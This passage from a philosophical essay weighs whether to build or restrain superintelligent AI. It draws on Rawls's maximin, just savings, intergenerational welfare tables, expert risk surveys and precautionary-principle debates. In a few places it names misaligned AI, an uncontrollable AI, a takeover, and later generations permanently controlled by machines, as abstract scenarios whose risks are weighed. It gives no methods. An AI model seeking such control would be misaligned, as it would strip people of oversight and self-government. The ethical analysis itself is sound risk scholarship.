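Several groups have tried to quantify the danger. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compared the audience at a Harvard event with AI researchers who had answered a 2023 survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked a panel of experts in May and June 2026 about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The institute's earlier *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project in which 22 people who disagreed about the danger worked together. The sceptics were mostly "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records.

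| Who answered | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | Nearly the same | Median between 40% and 60%, mean 50.5% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | Median 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | Median 10% |
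| Concerned experts | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptics | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |

The estimates vary partly because the questions differ. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or some broader existential catastrophe. The 2026 panel's two figures are compatible because they describe different futures. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The Harvard audience had also chosen to attend an event about the danger, which probably explains much of its pessimism.

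Wording can't explain the gap between the last two rows, though, because both groups answered the same question. The concerned experts' figure was about 170 times higher.

Broader surveys find plenty of concern but don't narrow the range of estimates. The 272 experts surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) judged each of 24 risks more than 5% likely to have catastrophic outcomes. An outcome can be catastrophic without threatening humanity's survival, so this figure isn't comparable to the estimates of extinction.

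Probability estimates that differ widely can still be informative. If three surgeons put the chance of dying in an operation at 1%, 5% and 20%, the patient learns that the risk is not negligible. But surgeons can draw on records of earlier operations, while forecasters have no earlier superintelligences to study and nobody can build up a track record of predicting human extinction. Rawls's relaxed standard of 2001 requires only that the probabilities be partly unreliable, and the forecasters' probabilities clearly are.

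How much the unreliability matters depends on the stakes. If the gain from safe AI is 1 and the loss from a catastrophe is *L*, both compared with never building, and *p* is the chance of catastrophe if people build, then building has the higher expected value when 1 − *p* is greater than *pL*, or *p* is below 1/(1 + *L*). Building stops being worthwhile once *L* exceeds 4 if the concerned experts' 20% is right, but only once *L* exceeds about 830 if the sceptics' 0.12% is right.

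In the earlier worked example, the present generation stood to gain 30 points from safe AI and lose 50 from a failure, so *L* was about 1.7. On those figures, concerned experts and sceptics would both favour building AI, so their disagreement would not affect the decision. But if the loss of all later generations makes a catastrophe 100 times as bad as safe AI is good, the decision depends entirely on which group is right. The lack of reliable probabilities is therefore a much stronger reason to use maximin when the chooser cares about future people than when the present generation considers only itself.

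This ignorance may also be temporary, unlike ignorance behind Rawls's veil. Steigleder and colleagues note that the extent of real ignorance is an open question. Scientists may have good reason to think an ice sheet is unlikely to collapse under present conditions, even if they don't know exactly what would trigger a collapse. Safety research might one day show something similar about AI and remove this reason for using maximin, so the reason supports waiting rather than a permanent ban.

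### Whether people can do without the gains

The retired teacher could turn down her cousin's company because her annuity already paid for everything she wanted. Hardly anyone would be as indifferent to a cure for their own cancer. Rawls's condition that people care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum could still hold if they can get most of AI's benefits without building the most dangerous systems.

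In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and high capability in one system. An auction bot is autonomous, a small language model is general, and the Go-playing program AlphaGo is highly capable at a single game. Aguirre would allow systems like these and, with more care, systems that combine two of the features. He calls all of these "tool AI" and would close off systems that have all three features. Tool AI can still hurt people, but he likens it to a chainsaw and a system with all three features to a pet tiger.

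On this view, society should give better tools to the biologists and chemists it already has, instead of running a million digital geniuses in a server farm. Aguirre accepts that immortality and cures for every disease would take longer, and calls this "a real cost". But he thinks a medical breakthrough would be of little use if AI had meanwhile caused a global conflict or the collapse of society.

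If therapies could restore old people to youthful health, as Bostrom hopes, the loss would be much larger. His case for building superintelligence depends on the assumption that such therapies would arrive much later without it. The disagreement is therefore as much about when they would arrive as about whether they are possible. If superintelligence would end ageing in 10 years and tool AI in 60, the 50-year delay would be short relative to human history, but most people over 40 today would die before tool AI produced the therapy.

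Experts expect large gains. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports their forecast that rapid progress could add 10 years to life expectancy and prevent over a million deaths from diseases that nobody can now eradicate. Very few people would be indifferent to 10 more years of life, even if none of this made them happier. Knowing how much of the gain tool AI could deliver would settle the matter, but nobody has shown this.

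Tool AI might also not stay a tool. Aguirre's answer to whether people could manage it is "a clear…maybe", and his optimism is about systems roughly as powerful as the best ones when he was writing. AI that does much of the work of building its successors already looks fairly autonomous, general and capable. Keeping to Aguirre's limit today might mean giving up some existing systems as well as stopping new ones.

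The economist Jonathan Aldred reads the condition differently, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He takes it to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no possible gain outweighs them. Someone could then desperately want a cure and still meet the condition, if they think no number of cures could make up for the end of humanity.

Many people probably think that no gain can outweigh a realistic chance of extinction, but this view is open to Harsanyi's objection about continuity. It implies that it makes no difference whether the chance is 10% or one in a million. People don't treat their own deaths this way. A patient with terminal cancer may sensibly take an experimental drug that has a 5% chance of killing them.

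### Whether restraint is acceptable, and to whom

If nothing else goes wrong, restraint leaves people with roughly the lives they have now. A healthy person in a rich country might find that satisfactory, but someone dying of a disease that AI might have cured would not.

Suppose such a patient has a remaining lifetime welfare of 5 without AI, 60 if AI is built safely and 4 if it fails. Maximin favors restraint because the worst outcome is 5 without AI and 4 with it. But the patient then gives up a possible gain of 55 to avoid a possible loss of 1, and Rawls rejected maximin as a general rule because of trade-offs like this. A patient who goes by expected value and counts only their own interests should prefer building AI if the probability of failure is below about 98%.

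McKinnon's argument about conditions that people could not accept leads to a different answer. Illness and death exist even in just societies, and people who forgo superintelligence can still have courts, schools and equal rights, which extinction would rule out. Restraint passes if it only has to leave people with a decent society, but fails if every individual must find the result acceptable. Rawls would probably have applied the first test, since he meant his principles for large institutions. The patient may reasonably find that answer unsatisfying.

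Shue replies to people who think their burden is unfair by imagining a generation of parents who face a climate disaster because the grandparents did too little to prevent it. Following the philosopher Anja Karnein, he says the parents have a genuine complaint against the grandparents but still owe protection to the people who come after them. This is a good reply to an investor who would lose money if AI slowed down, but a much weaker one to the patient, because Shue requires that the burden not be excessive and believes the burden of climate policy is lighter than people often think.

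Aguirre argues that humanity can wait and build superintelligence later if it finds a safe way, and that almost everyone will still benefit. This resembles what economists call option value, the extra value people should put on reversible choices when they expect to learn more. A pause is reversible for humanity, but not for someone who dies during it.

Restraint may not guarantee the minimum. The median expert on the 2026 panel attributed only about 30% of this century's global catastrophic risk to AI if progress is slow. Most of the risk in that scenario would therefore come from other sources, and advanced AI might help prevent some of it.

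### Many choosers and blurred options

Steigleder and colleagues think precautionary principles attract climate ethicists partly because they seem to avoid a difficult weighing of risks. If one option is safe and cheap and the other could end civilisation, the choice is easy. Steigleder and colleagues don't believe climate policy offers such a choice, and they say much of their criticism applies to their own earlier work.

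Making ammonia, plastics, steel and cement produces 31% of annual greenhouse gas emissions, more than generating electricity does. Fertiliser made from ammonia also helps feed billions of people. Replacing all this quickly could cause hunger and poverty. A poor country might act responsibly by burning coal to develop its economy, even though the result would be catastrophic if every country did the same.

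The lack of a single chooser is at least as serious a problem for AI. Cappelen and colleagues describe AI development as a race that no single player can stop, because a ban needs worldwide agreement while each player wants the benefits for itself. Suppose two countries can build superintelligence. If one holds back and the other's attempt ends in catastrophe, both suffer it. Each country's worst outcome is therefore the same whether it builds or not, so maximin ranks the two options equally, even if holding back would halve the chance of catastrophe.

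Such agreements may be possible. Cappelen and colleagues mention the treaties against chemical weapons and the taboo against human cloning. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. But preventing every company in the world from building a system would be much harder than stopping one company's release.

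The options are also unclear, since a ban on anything more powerful than today's AI would leave people arguing about where the line is. Cappelen and colleagues consider clearer but more drastic bans, on machine learning or even on programming languages. Those would also take away the tools that Aguirre wants to give to medical researchers. Because the clearer bans take away more, it is harder to claim that people would lose little by them.

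Restraint is easier to justify for advanced AI than for climate change in one respect, because people would have to give up less. Cutting emissions means replacing things that people already depend on for food and heat, and in some cases nobody knows how to replace them. Nobody depends on superintelligence yet, so the main losses from restraint would be future ones, such as delayed cures.

When every option could end in catastrophe, Pissarskoi suggests choosing the one whose bad consequences people could still control. This seems to favour restraint, because governments can lift a ban but may be unable to switch off a superintelligence. Steigleder and colleagues doubt that social disasters are generally easier to control than natural ones. Their doubt matters here too, because trying to enforce a worldwide ban could lead to a war between nuclear powers.

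Gardiner's principle most strongly supports an enforceable international agreement that bans superintelligence but allows tool AI. The threat is realistic enough, the probabilities are unreliable, and extinction is plainly unacceptable. Whether the agreement meets the condition that people would lose little by it depends on the disputed claim that tool AI can deliver most of the benefits in reasonable time. For many people who are already old or seriously ill, this condition fails unless those benefits come very soon. Whether the guaranteed minimum is acceptable depends on how dangerous the world would be without superintelligence. The principle gives much weaker support to a ban on all machine learning, which would sacrifice too much, and almost none to one country stopping alone.

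## Which generation is worst off

Under an international ban on superintelligence, people now alive would give up treatments they might have lived to receive, while people born two centuries from now might owe their existence to the ban. One way to handle such conflicts between generations is maximin, which gives priority to the generation that fares worst. A society using it compares how well each generation would fare over its life under each policy, and chooses the policy whose worst-off generation fares best.

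Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long (2007) state the rule formally in *A Mixed Bentham-Rawls Criterion for Intergenerational Equity*. They treat everyone within a generation as equally well off and write *u*ₜ for generation *t*'s standard of living. One future, with levels *u*₁, *u*₂, *u*₃, …, is better than another, with levels *v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃, …, exactly when the smallest *u* is larger than the smallest *v*. Like the difference principle, the rule compares groups of people and applies even when nothing is uncertain.

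### Why maximin forbids saving

In a society of three generations where nobody saves, each generation has a standard of living of 100. If the first generation spends less on itself and invests in schools and machinery, the levels become 90, 110 and 121. The later generations gain 31 between them and the first loses only 10, but maximin forbids the saving because the lowest level falls from 100 to 90. It would forbid the saving even if the third generation would reach 10,000.

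Rawls himself warned that unmodified maximin leads to "either no saving at all or not enough saving to improve social circumstances", as Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long quote. The economist Kenneth Arrow came to the same conclusion in a 1973 review of *A Theory of Justice*. He added that technical progress makes each generation richer than the last even if nobody saves, so the first generation is worst off by a wider margin. Under maximin, it should then let its factories wear out and spend the money on itself. Robert Solow's 1974 work on economic growth also contains the no-saving result, according to HET Website's *Intertemporal Justice*.

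Arrow found an exception for growing populations. If people save nothing while the population grows, each worker has less equipment and later generations become poorer. Maximin then requires a savings rate equal to population growth multiplied by the ratio of capital to annual output. If the population grows by 1% a year and capital is worth three years' output, people should save 3% of what they produce. This keeps later generations exactly as well off as the first.

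Uncertainty about the future can also be a reason to save. Calvo (1977), in *Optimal Maximin Accumulation with Uncertain Future Technology*, showed that maximin leads to at least as much saving when future technology is uncertain as when it is certain. Suppose a farming community consumes 100 units of grain, but a blight might cut the next generation's consumption to 80. If the community stores 10 units, after a blight both generations have 90, so the lowest level rises from 80 to 90. Maximin across generations therefore doesn't always favor the present. It does when later people will be richer anyway, as many people expect if AI is safe.

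### The just savings principle

Rawls found the no-saving result unacceptable and gave saving its own rule, the just savings principle, which sets how much each generation must save so that just institutions can exist and last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* describes two stages. In the accumulation stage, each generation saves because later people could not otherwise live under just institutions. In the steady-state stage, those institutions are secure, and people need only maintain them and pass on at least as much as they received. Rawls expected poor generations to save a smaller share of their income than rich ones. He also counted knowledge and culture as capital, so a generation can save by teaching its children well.

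If just institutions need a level of 110, the first generation in the example must save, even though that leaves it worst off. The second generation, which lives at 110, must maintain those institutions but has no duty to raise the third to 121. Picchio (2024) points out in *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth* that the savings principle takes priority over the difference principle, so a society may not enrich its poorest members by using up what later generations need for just institutions.

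It is hard to explain why anyone in the original position would agree to save for later generations. The parties know that they all belong to the same generation but not which one it is. Earlier generations have either saved or not, and nothing the parties decide can change that. Later generations can't repay them. Brandstedt (2016), in *The Savings Problem in the Original Position*, compares their situation to a prisoner's dilemma, because saving nothing is the self-interested choice whatever the other generations do.

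In 1971 Rawls dealt with the problem by assuming that the parties care about their descendants, as heads of families do. Jane English (1977), in *Justice between generations*, argued that he had built the answer into his premises instead of deriving it from the theory. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Jane English on Rawls and duties to future generations*, describes her other objections that not everyone has children to save for and that Rawls never says how much the parties care. English asked whether the parties would starve to send their children to college or merely buy a cheaper car. In the three-generation example, the first generation gives up 10 so that the second can gain 10. Parents who care about their children half as much as about themselves, and not at all about their grandchildren, would refuse.

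Arrow also objected that if concern for the future rests on family ties, only parents should pay for schools and public works, perhaps in proportion to how many children they have. He and Partha Dasgupta found that later generations might abandon plans based on such ties. The first generation might favour a plan that is generous to its children and grandchildren but much less generous to later descendants. Once the grandchildren are in charge, they abandon the plan because their own children would be the next to lose out. HET Website describes a later proof that this outcome is possible but not inevitable.

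Rawls eventually dropped the assumption about families. Under his later test, which Thomas Nagel, Derek Parfit and English had proposed, the parties must choose a savings rule that they would want all earlier generations to have followed. A generation that has inherited railways, vaccines and courts is unlikely to want its ancestors to have saved nothing, so it must accept a duty to save for its successors.

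The first generation has no such inheritance, and the parties can't rule out belonging to it. Picchio illustrates the problem with these levels of income and wealth:

| Rule | First generation | Second | Third | Later ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No saving | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Just savings | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

A party who follows maximin would choose no saving, to guarantee 2. Picchio replies that the parties' decision doesn't meet Rawls's conditions for using maximin, because they have a lot to gain above 2, and living at 1 is bearable when a fair savings rule requires little from poor generations. He suggests that they use maximax, the rule that picks the option with the best possible outcome. This seems to go too far, since someone can risk a small loss for the chance of a large gain without ignoring bad outcomes. But Picchio allows maximax only where there is no outcome that people could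 hardly accept, and that condition matters a good deal for AI.

### Mixing the total with the minimum

One can also give the worst-off generation some priority without giving it a veto. Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long propose a mixed Bentham-Rawls criterion, which adds up everyone's welfare in the manner of the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham and then gives extra weight to the lowest level. If θ is the weight on the minimum, between 0 and 1, the value of a future is

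*W* = (1 − θ) × total welfare + θ × lowest level.

In the three-generation example, without any discounting of later welfare, this gives:

- No saving: 300(1 − θ) + 100θ = 300 − 200θ
- Saving: 321(1 − θ) + 90θ = 321 − 231θ

Saving is better when 21 is greater than 31θ, that is, when the weight θ on the minimum is below about 0.68. Above that, not saving is better, as it is under maximin. With equal weight on the total and the minimum, saving scores 205.5 and not saving scores 200.

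The threshold depends on how many generations one counts. If a fourth generation would live at 100 without saving and 133 with it, the threshold rises to about 0.84, and it approaches 1 as more generations benefit. Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long assume infinitely many generations, so they discount later welfare to keep the total finite. Discounting lowers the threshold, to about 0.38 in the original example if each generation counts two thirds as much as the one before.

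Rawls rejected discounting people's welfare merely because they live later, and the effect of discounting over long periods helps to explain why. At 5% a year, a loss of $100 trillion in 200 years' time counts as less than $6 billion today. The economist Graciela Chichilnisky calls such discounting "dictatorship of the present", because nothing that happens to sufficiently distant generations can change the decision. By analogy, Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long say that a criterion should also avoid dictatorship of the least advantaged. *The Mixed Bentham-Rawls Intertemporal Choice Criterion and Rawls' Just Savings Principle*, a later paper on their formula, shows in a worked example that the poorest generations do better as the formula gives more weight to the minimum level of welfare.

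In a related argument, Steven Wall claims in *Just savings and the difference principle* that the reasons for just savings are also reasons to replace the difference principle with something less egalitarian. One candidate is the priority view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but a large enough benefit to a better-off person can still outweigh a small one to a worse-off person. A simple model of this view adds up the square root of each generation's welfare. Saving then scores about 30.97 and not saving scores 30, so the priority view permits the saving too. But it may demand too much, because there could be so many later generations that small benefits to each would outweigh severe sacrifices now.

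### Who is worst off if AI fails

In the earlier worked example about AI, the present generation has the lowest level wherever the generations differ:

| Option | Lowest level if AI is safe | Lowest level if AI fails |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 90 (present generation) | 10 (present generation) |
| Delay | 65 (present generation) | 30 (present generation) |
| Never build | 60 (both generations) | 60 (both generations) |

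If AI is sure to be safe, maximin favours building it now, because 90 is the highest of the three minimums. Delay would resemble saving in the earlier example, except that the present generation would lose 25 points without benefiting the next, which would stay at 100.

If AI may fail, the generation that dies in the catastrophe is worst off, and never building has the best worst case. This conclusion uses maximin twice, first to find the worst-off generation in each outcome and then to find the worst outcome of each option. The case for never building depends mainly on the second use. Someone who gave the worst-off generation absolute priority but weighed the outcomes by their probabilities would prefer building now to never building whenever the chance of failure was below 37.5%. The threshold is the same as when the present generation considered only itself, because it is the worst off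 in every outcome of building. On these figures, fairness to the worst-off generation doesn't support restraint unless Rawls's conditions also justify maximin under uncertainty.

Priority for the worst-off generation can even make a society less cautious. Compare building now with a delay that would make AI completely safe, and weigh the outcomes by their probabilities:

| What the chooser cares about | Build now if the chance of failure is below |
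|---|---|
| Only the worst-off generation | 31% |
| Half the weight on the worst-off, half on the total (two generations) | 19% |
| Total welfare of two generations | 14% |
| Total welfare of the present generation and 100 later ones | 0.25% |

A chooser who puts more weight on the worst-off generation accepts more risk. The later generations would live at 100 after either choice if all went well, so haste wouldn't benefit them and could make them lose everything. But a chooser who looks only at the minimum ignores them, because they are never the worst off. Someone who wants restraint for the sake of a long future should therefore be wary of basing the argument on the worst-off generation.

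### Generations that never exist

These figures leave out any generation that a catastrophe prevents. In the worked example, that doesn't affect which option comes first under maximin, but it can in other cases. Imagine an AI system that gives the present generation long and comfortable lives, worth 70, and is certain to prevent anyone from having children. Without it, the present and next generations would both live at 60. The verdict depends on what one enters for the missing generation:

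| Entry for the missing generation | Lowest level with the AI | Lowest level without it | Maximin selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 60 | The AI |
| 0 | 0 | 60 | No AI |
| 40 | 40 | 60 | No AI |

If one leaves out generations that never exist, maximin ranks certain extinction above a slightly poorer future, because extinction removes the people who would have been worst off from the comparison. This conclusion is very hard to believe, and it doesn't depend on uncertainty or impatience.

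Entering zero avoids this result but needs some justification. *The structure of critical sets*, by Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, follows the usual convention in population ethics, under which zero stands for a neutral life. Never existing may not be equivalent to living such a life, since there is nobody to find nonexistence neutral. The paper also describes a critical level, the welfare at which adding a person makes a population neither better nor worse. The 40 in the table applies this idea to a whole generation. Using 40 gives the intuitive answer here, but if life without the AI were worth only 35, maximin would again choose extinction.

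Counting generations that never exist as zero also causes a problem over long periods. Humanity will presumably die out eventually, so every possible future contains some of these empty generations and has a lowest level of zero. Maximin would then rank every policy equally. Leximin could break the tie, but it would favour whichever future had the fewest empty generations, so it would prefer 1,001 generations with lives barely worth living to 1,000 very happy ones.

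A commenter on *Jane English on Rawls and duties to future generations* claimed that Rawls's difference principle would endorse extinction, because some future people will probably have terrible lives and extinction would prevent those lives. The commenter made exceptions, for instance if dying out would itself involve lives worse than any it prevented. An AI catastrophe might fall under that exception, because it would kill billions of living people. But over thousands of generations, somebody would very likely have an even worse life, so the exception does little to avoid the conclusion if one compares individuals.

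The post's author replied that the difference principle applies to laws and institutions, not to every action, since otherwise it might forbid people to have a child who could turn out to be poor. This seems right as a defence of Rawls, who gave Harsanyi a similar answer about the antibiotic and placed the duty to preserve just institutions above the difference principle. But the reply does not help someone who takes maximin out of Rawls's theory and applies it to everyone who will ever live, because doing so removes the restrictions that stopped maximin from recommending extinction.

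The reply also doesn't explain why extinction is bad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, possible people have no right to be born, so a theory based on the rights of future people may give no reason to prefer a flourishing future to one without people. Other reasons concern people who already exist. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler suggests that many things people value, such as research or a tradition they help to carry on, lose much of their point if nobody comes afterwards. McKinnon argues that creating a means of extinction makes people less secure even if extinction never happens. Both arguments give reasons against reckless AI development, and neither requires assigning a welfare level to someone who never lives.

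An apparently simpler approach is to let every possible generation take part in the original position. The parties would have an obvious interest in survival, and the post about English suggests they would agree to bring as many people into existence as the difference principle allowed. Brandstedt doubts that anyone can imagine such a meeting. Each decision would prevent some of the represented people from ever existing, and it is unclear how their representatives could accept it. Arrhenius and Andersson make the more general point in *Constructivist Contractualism and Future Generations* that theories like Rawls's depend on whom one includes in the "we" that must accept the principles. If possible people are included, the theory strongly favours survival, partly because of that choice.

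### What later generations would want earlier ones to have done

Porter and Gibbons argue in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty* that Rawls's original position gives the parties a strong reason to reduce existential risk, even without appealing to possible people. They define an existential catastrophe as anything that permanently destroys humanity's ability to develop two capacities Rawls thought fundamental: a sense of justice and a conception of a good life. Extinction would do this, and so would a worldwide system of oppression that nobody could ever escape.

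Porter and Gibbons start from Rawls's later test, which requires the parties to choose principles that they would want all earlier generations to have followed. No generation would want its ancestors to have been careless with its survival. They add that Rawls recognised a principle that comes before even the basic liberties, which requires a society to meet its citizens' basic needs so that they can use their rights. A catastrophe that kills everyone violates this principle. They also think Rawls missed the issue partly because he expected later generations to be better off than earlier ones, and so never discussed saving for a future that might be worse.

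One objection is that the parties represent only people who exist. Suppose an earlier generation had accepted a 10% chance of extinction in order to double the living standards of everyone who came later. No later generation would exist to complain if the gamble had failed, and any that did exist would have the higher living standards and might be glad that its ancestors took the chance. Asking what later generations would have wanted therefore seems to include only people for whom the gamble succeeded.

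Porter and Gibbons reply that the duty comes from cooperation between generations, not from the interests of particular future people. Rawls sees society as a system of such cooperation, and each generation would violate it by handing the next a growing chance of catastrophe. This seems right about dangers that persist. A generation that inherits thousands of nuclear weapons, or an AI system that it can't control and that hasn't yet turned against it, has good reason to wish its ancestors hadn't created the danger. The reply is less convincing about a gamble that is over before anyone else is born.

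A separate argument concerns the generation that faces the danger. Porter and Gibbons cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that total existential risk over the next century is roughly 1 in 6. They argue that people facing a risk near that size would want principles that helped them reduce it, even if they cared nothing about later generations. An AI catastrophe would kill people who exist and can object, so this argument avoids the problem of consulting only the winners. But it must also count those people's other interests in the same way, including their interest in cures.

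Applying the argument to AI also requires deciding whether AI is an existential risk. Behind the veil of ignorance, the parties know only well-established general facts. Porter and Gibbons count the dangers of asteroids, nuclear war and engineered pandemics among these, but list misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human values, among the dangers that people still dispute. The parties might therefore agree to a general duty to reduce existential risk without knowing whether it covers AI. Citizens would have to settle that once the veil was lifted, using the conflicting estimates they have.

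Porter and Gibbons draw a conclusion about democracy, not AI. They doubt that democracies always minimise existential risk, because voters are ignorant and election cycles are short. They conclude that the parties have some reason to let societies experiment with other systems that still protect basic liberties. Someone can accept that the parties would want less existential risk but still reject this conclusion, perhaps because they expect unelected rulers to be more reckless.

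### Whether justice requires preservation but not enrichment

The steady-state stage suggests a more direct argument for restraint. Once just institutions are secure, Rawls requires people to preserve them but not to make their descendants richer. If building advanced AI for greater wealth would endanger those institutions, a society that built it would be risking something it owes later generations to give them wealth it doesn't owe them. In the worked example, if a level of 55 is enough for just institutions, never building AI meets the requirement at 60, and the next generation has no claim of justice to the other 40 points.

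English accepted that a very poor society might have no duty of justice to begin the saving that leads to centuries of progress, although people might want that progress for other reasons. Rawls puts justice ahead of other social goals, so on her view too, the risk of ruin would count for more than the loss of that progress.

The argument assumes that the world has reached the steady-state stage, which is doubtful. Many people live under governments that deny them basic liberties, and many others are too poor to make much use of the liberties they have. A society in the accumulation stage owes its successors real improvement. If AI would help poor countries build working schools, courts and hospitals, those benefits are part of what justice requires, and forgoing them would be the same kind of loss that restraint is meant to prevent. The argument is stronger for a rich democracy considering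 only its own future than for the whole world.

Not every benefit of AI is enrichment. The principle about basic needs that Porter and Gibbons use against existential risk also applies to illness, since someone dying of cancer can't make much use of the right to vote. A malaria vaccine, unlike a faster way of making films, is not a luxury. Anyone who relies on the distinction between preservation and enrichment has to sort the expected benefits of AI this way, and the most valuable ones are mostly medical.

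Picchio argues that justice never stops requiring growth, because the parties prefer more wealth to less and would choose a savings principle under which living standards keep rising. On this view, a society that forgoes AI may deprive later generations of something it owes them. But his argument assumes that there are no outcomes people could hardly accept. That assumption is reasonable when growth requires an early generation to have a living standard of 1 instead of 2, but not when it could lead to extinction. So even someone who agrees with Picchio about ordinary saving has no reason yet to gamble on dangerous AI.

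A duty to preserve institutions also doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable. No generation can be certain of passing on its institutions, and Rawls limited what each generation must give up for its successors. A two-year pause that cut the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 1% looks like a fair share of the burden, but a century without new medicines to cut it from one in a million to one in two million does not. The just savings principle supports treating ruin as worse than a missed gain of the same size, but the probability of ruin still matters.

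It is also unclear whether extinction would break the just savings principle. Rawls assumed that later generations would exist and asked what to leave them, but if everyone dies, nobody inherits a damaged constitution or an empty treasury. The victims with the clearest complaint are the people who die. The principle applies much more easily to an AI catastrophe that leaves survivors. If a failed attempt to build AI gave the present generation a level of 40 and left all later ones at 5, permanently controlled by machines or by a small group of people who owned them, the later generations would exist and would be worst off. They would also have lost the just institutions that their ancestors had a duty to preserve. That outcome would be wrong under both maximin across generations and the just savings principle, whatever one thinks about people who are never born.

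## Do precautionary rules forbid all risky progress?

The worked example has so far assumed that people who never build advanced AI have a steady welfare of 60, which ignores other possible catastrophes. An engineered pandemic, for example, might kill people whom a safe AI would have protected. If the possibility that a technology will cause a catastrophe is reason enough to avoid it, the possibility that it will prevent one seems an equally good reason to build it. Critics conclude that a strong precautionary principle, applied consistently, forbids every option.

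### What a precautionary principle contains

Turner and Hartzell (2004) explain in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that the philosopher Neil Manson found the same three parts in every precautionary principle. A harm condition identifies the damage to worry about, a knowledge condition sets how much evidence people need that an activity would cause it, and a remedy states what they should do. For example, a restaurant owner worried about food poisoning (the harm) might take oysters off the menu (the remedy) after two diners fall ill (the evidence), without waiting for a laboratory test.

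Changing any part produces a different principle. Some possibilities for AI are:

| Part | Less demanding | More demanding |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | AI kills most or all people | AI damages anyone's health |
| Knowledge | Researchers can explain how it would happen and have some evidence | Nobody can rule it out |
| Remedy | Test AI systems before release | Stop building them |

Someone can mix entries from the two columns, so even this short list yields eight principles, and an objection to one of them may not affect the others. The remedy varies most, and Turner and Hartzell distinguish between abstaining from an activity, making the harm less likely, limiting the damage, and repairing it afterwards. An AI company could decline to build a system, test it thoroughly, keep it away from power grids, or set aside money for victims, though the money would be no use against extinction.

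Weak versions of the precautionary principle, such as the Rio Declaration's, only rule out using scientific uncertainty as a reason not to take precautions. Turner and Hartzell point out that a company could comply without taking any precautions, as long as it didn't give that reason. It could say instead that precautions were too much trouble.

Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, sums up strong versions of the precautionary principle as the view that if we can't rule out serious harm, we must take serious measures to prevent it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), quotes a stricter wording from a 1982 United Nations charter, under which activities should not proceed where "potential adverse effects are not fully understood". A government that applied this rule to AI would have to stop almost every new model, since nobody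 fully understands what any of them might do.

Critics say that weak versions of the precautionary principle are trivial, because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions, and that strong versions contradict themselves. Steel calls this the dilemma objection in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. The charge of triviality seems too harsh. Regulators did wait for proof about asbestos, and a government that refused to regulate AI until someone had proved it could cause a catastrophe would violate even a weak version. But a weak version can't support a ban by itself, so a case for strong restraint has to answer the charge of contradiction.

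### How a remedy can trigger the rule against itself

Manson criticized a version of the precautionary principle that he called the catastrophe principle, which requires a remedy whenever a catastrophe is merely possible. He compared it to the philosopher Blaise Pascal's argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might lead to eternal suffering. The usual reply is that there might instead be a God who rewards people for following the evidence and punishes those who believe out of prudence, so if mere possibilities count, believing is as dangerous as not believing.

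Manson argues that any precaution might also lead to catastrophe. Countries might go to war over a ban on AI, secret laboratories might build it with less care, or a pandemic might occur that AI would have stopped. The catastrophe principle applies even if these outcomes are unlikely, so anyone who follows it must avoid banning AI as well as building it.

Sunstein makes the same objection to strong precautionary principles in general. A new medicine may harm the people who take it, but if a regulator keeps it off the market, people may die of the disease. A principle that forbids creating any risk to health forbids both approving the medicine and blocking it, along with every compromise between them. *Future technologies, dystopic futures and the precautionary principle* (2005) applies this argument to AI, nanotechnology and genetic engineering, and concludes that versions of the principle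 strong enough to support significant restrictions lead to contradictory policies.

Sunstein also explains why people don't notice the contradiction. They dislike losing what they have more than they like gaining something equally valuable, so a cure that never arrives bothers them less than a new danger. They also tend to assume that nature is benign, to fear whatever comes easily to mind, and to overlook the side effects of regulation. Some of this plausibly applies to AI. But these habits don't all favour restraint. Many people have lived through a pandemic, so it may come to mind more easily than an AI takeover, which has never happened. A bias may also explain why someone worries more about one danger than another, but it doesn't show which danger is greater.

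Defenders reply that Sunstein attacks a version of the precautionary principle that hardly anyone holds. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his argument assumes that any risk triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and not acting are usually about equal. Most versions apply only to severe dangers, and in many historical cases the risks were very unequal. Replacing asbestos earlier would have cost money, for example, but people died because it stayed in use. This is a good reply about asbestos, but with AI, both acting and not acting might carry severe dangers.

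### A pandemic in the table

The worked example can include such a danger. Suppose that an engineered pandemic may be coming and that only a safe AI would stop it. The figures are lifetime welfare for the present generation.

| Option | AI would be safe, no pandemic | AI would be safe, pandemic coming | AI would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| Delay | 65 | 10 | 30 |
| Never build | 60 | 10 | 60 |

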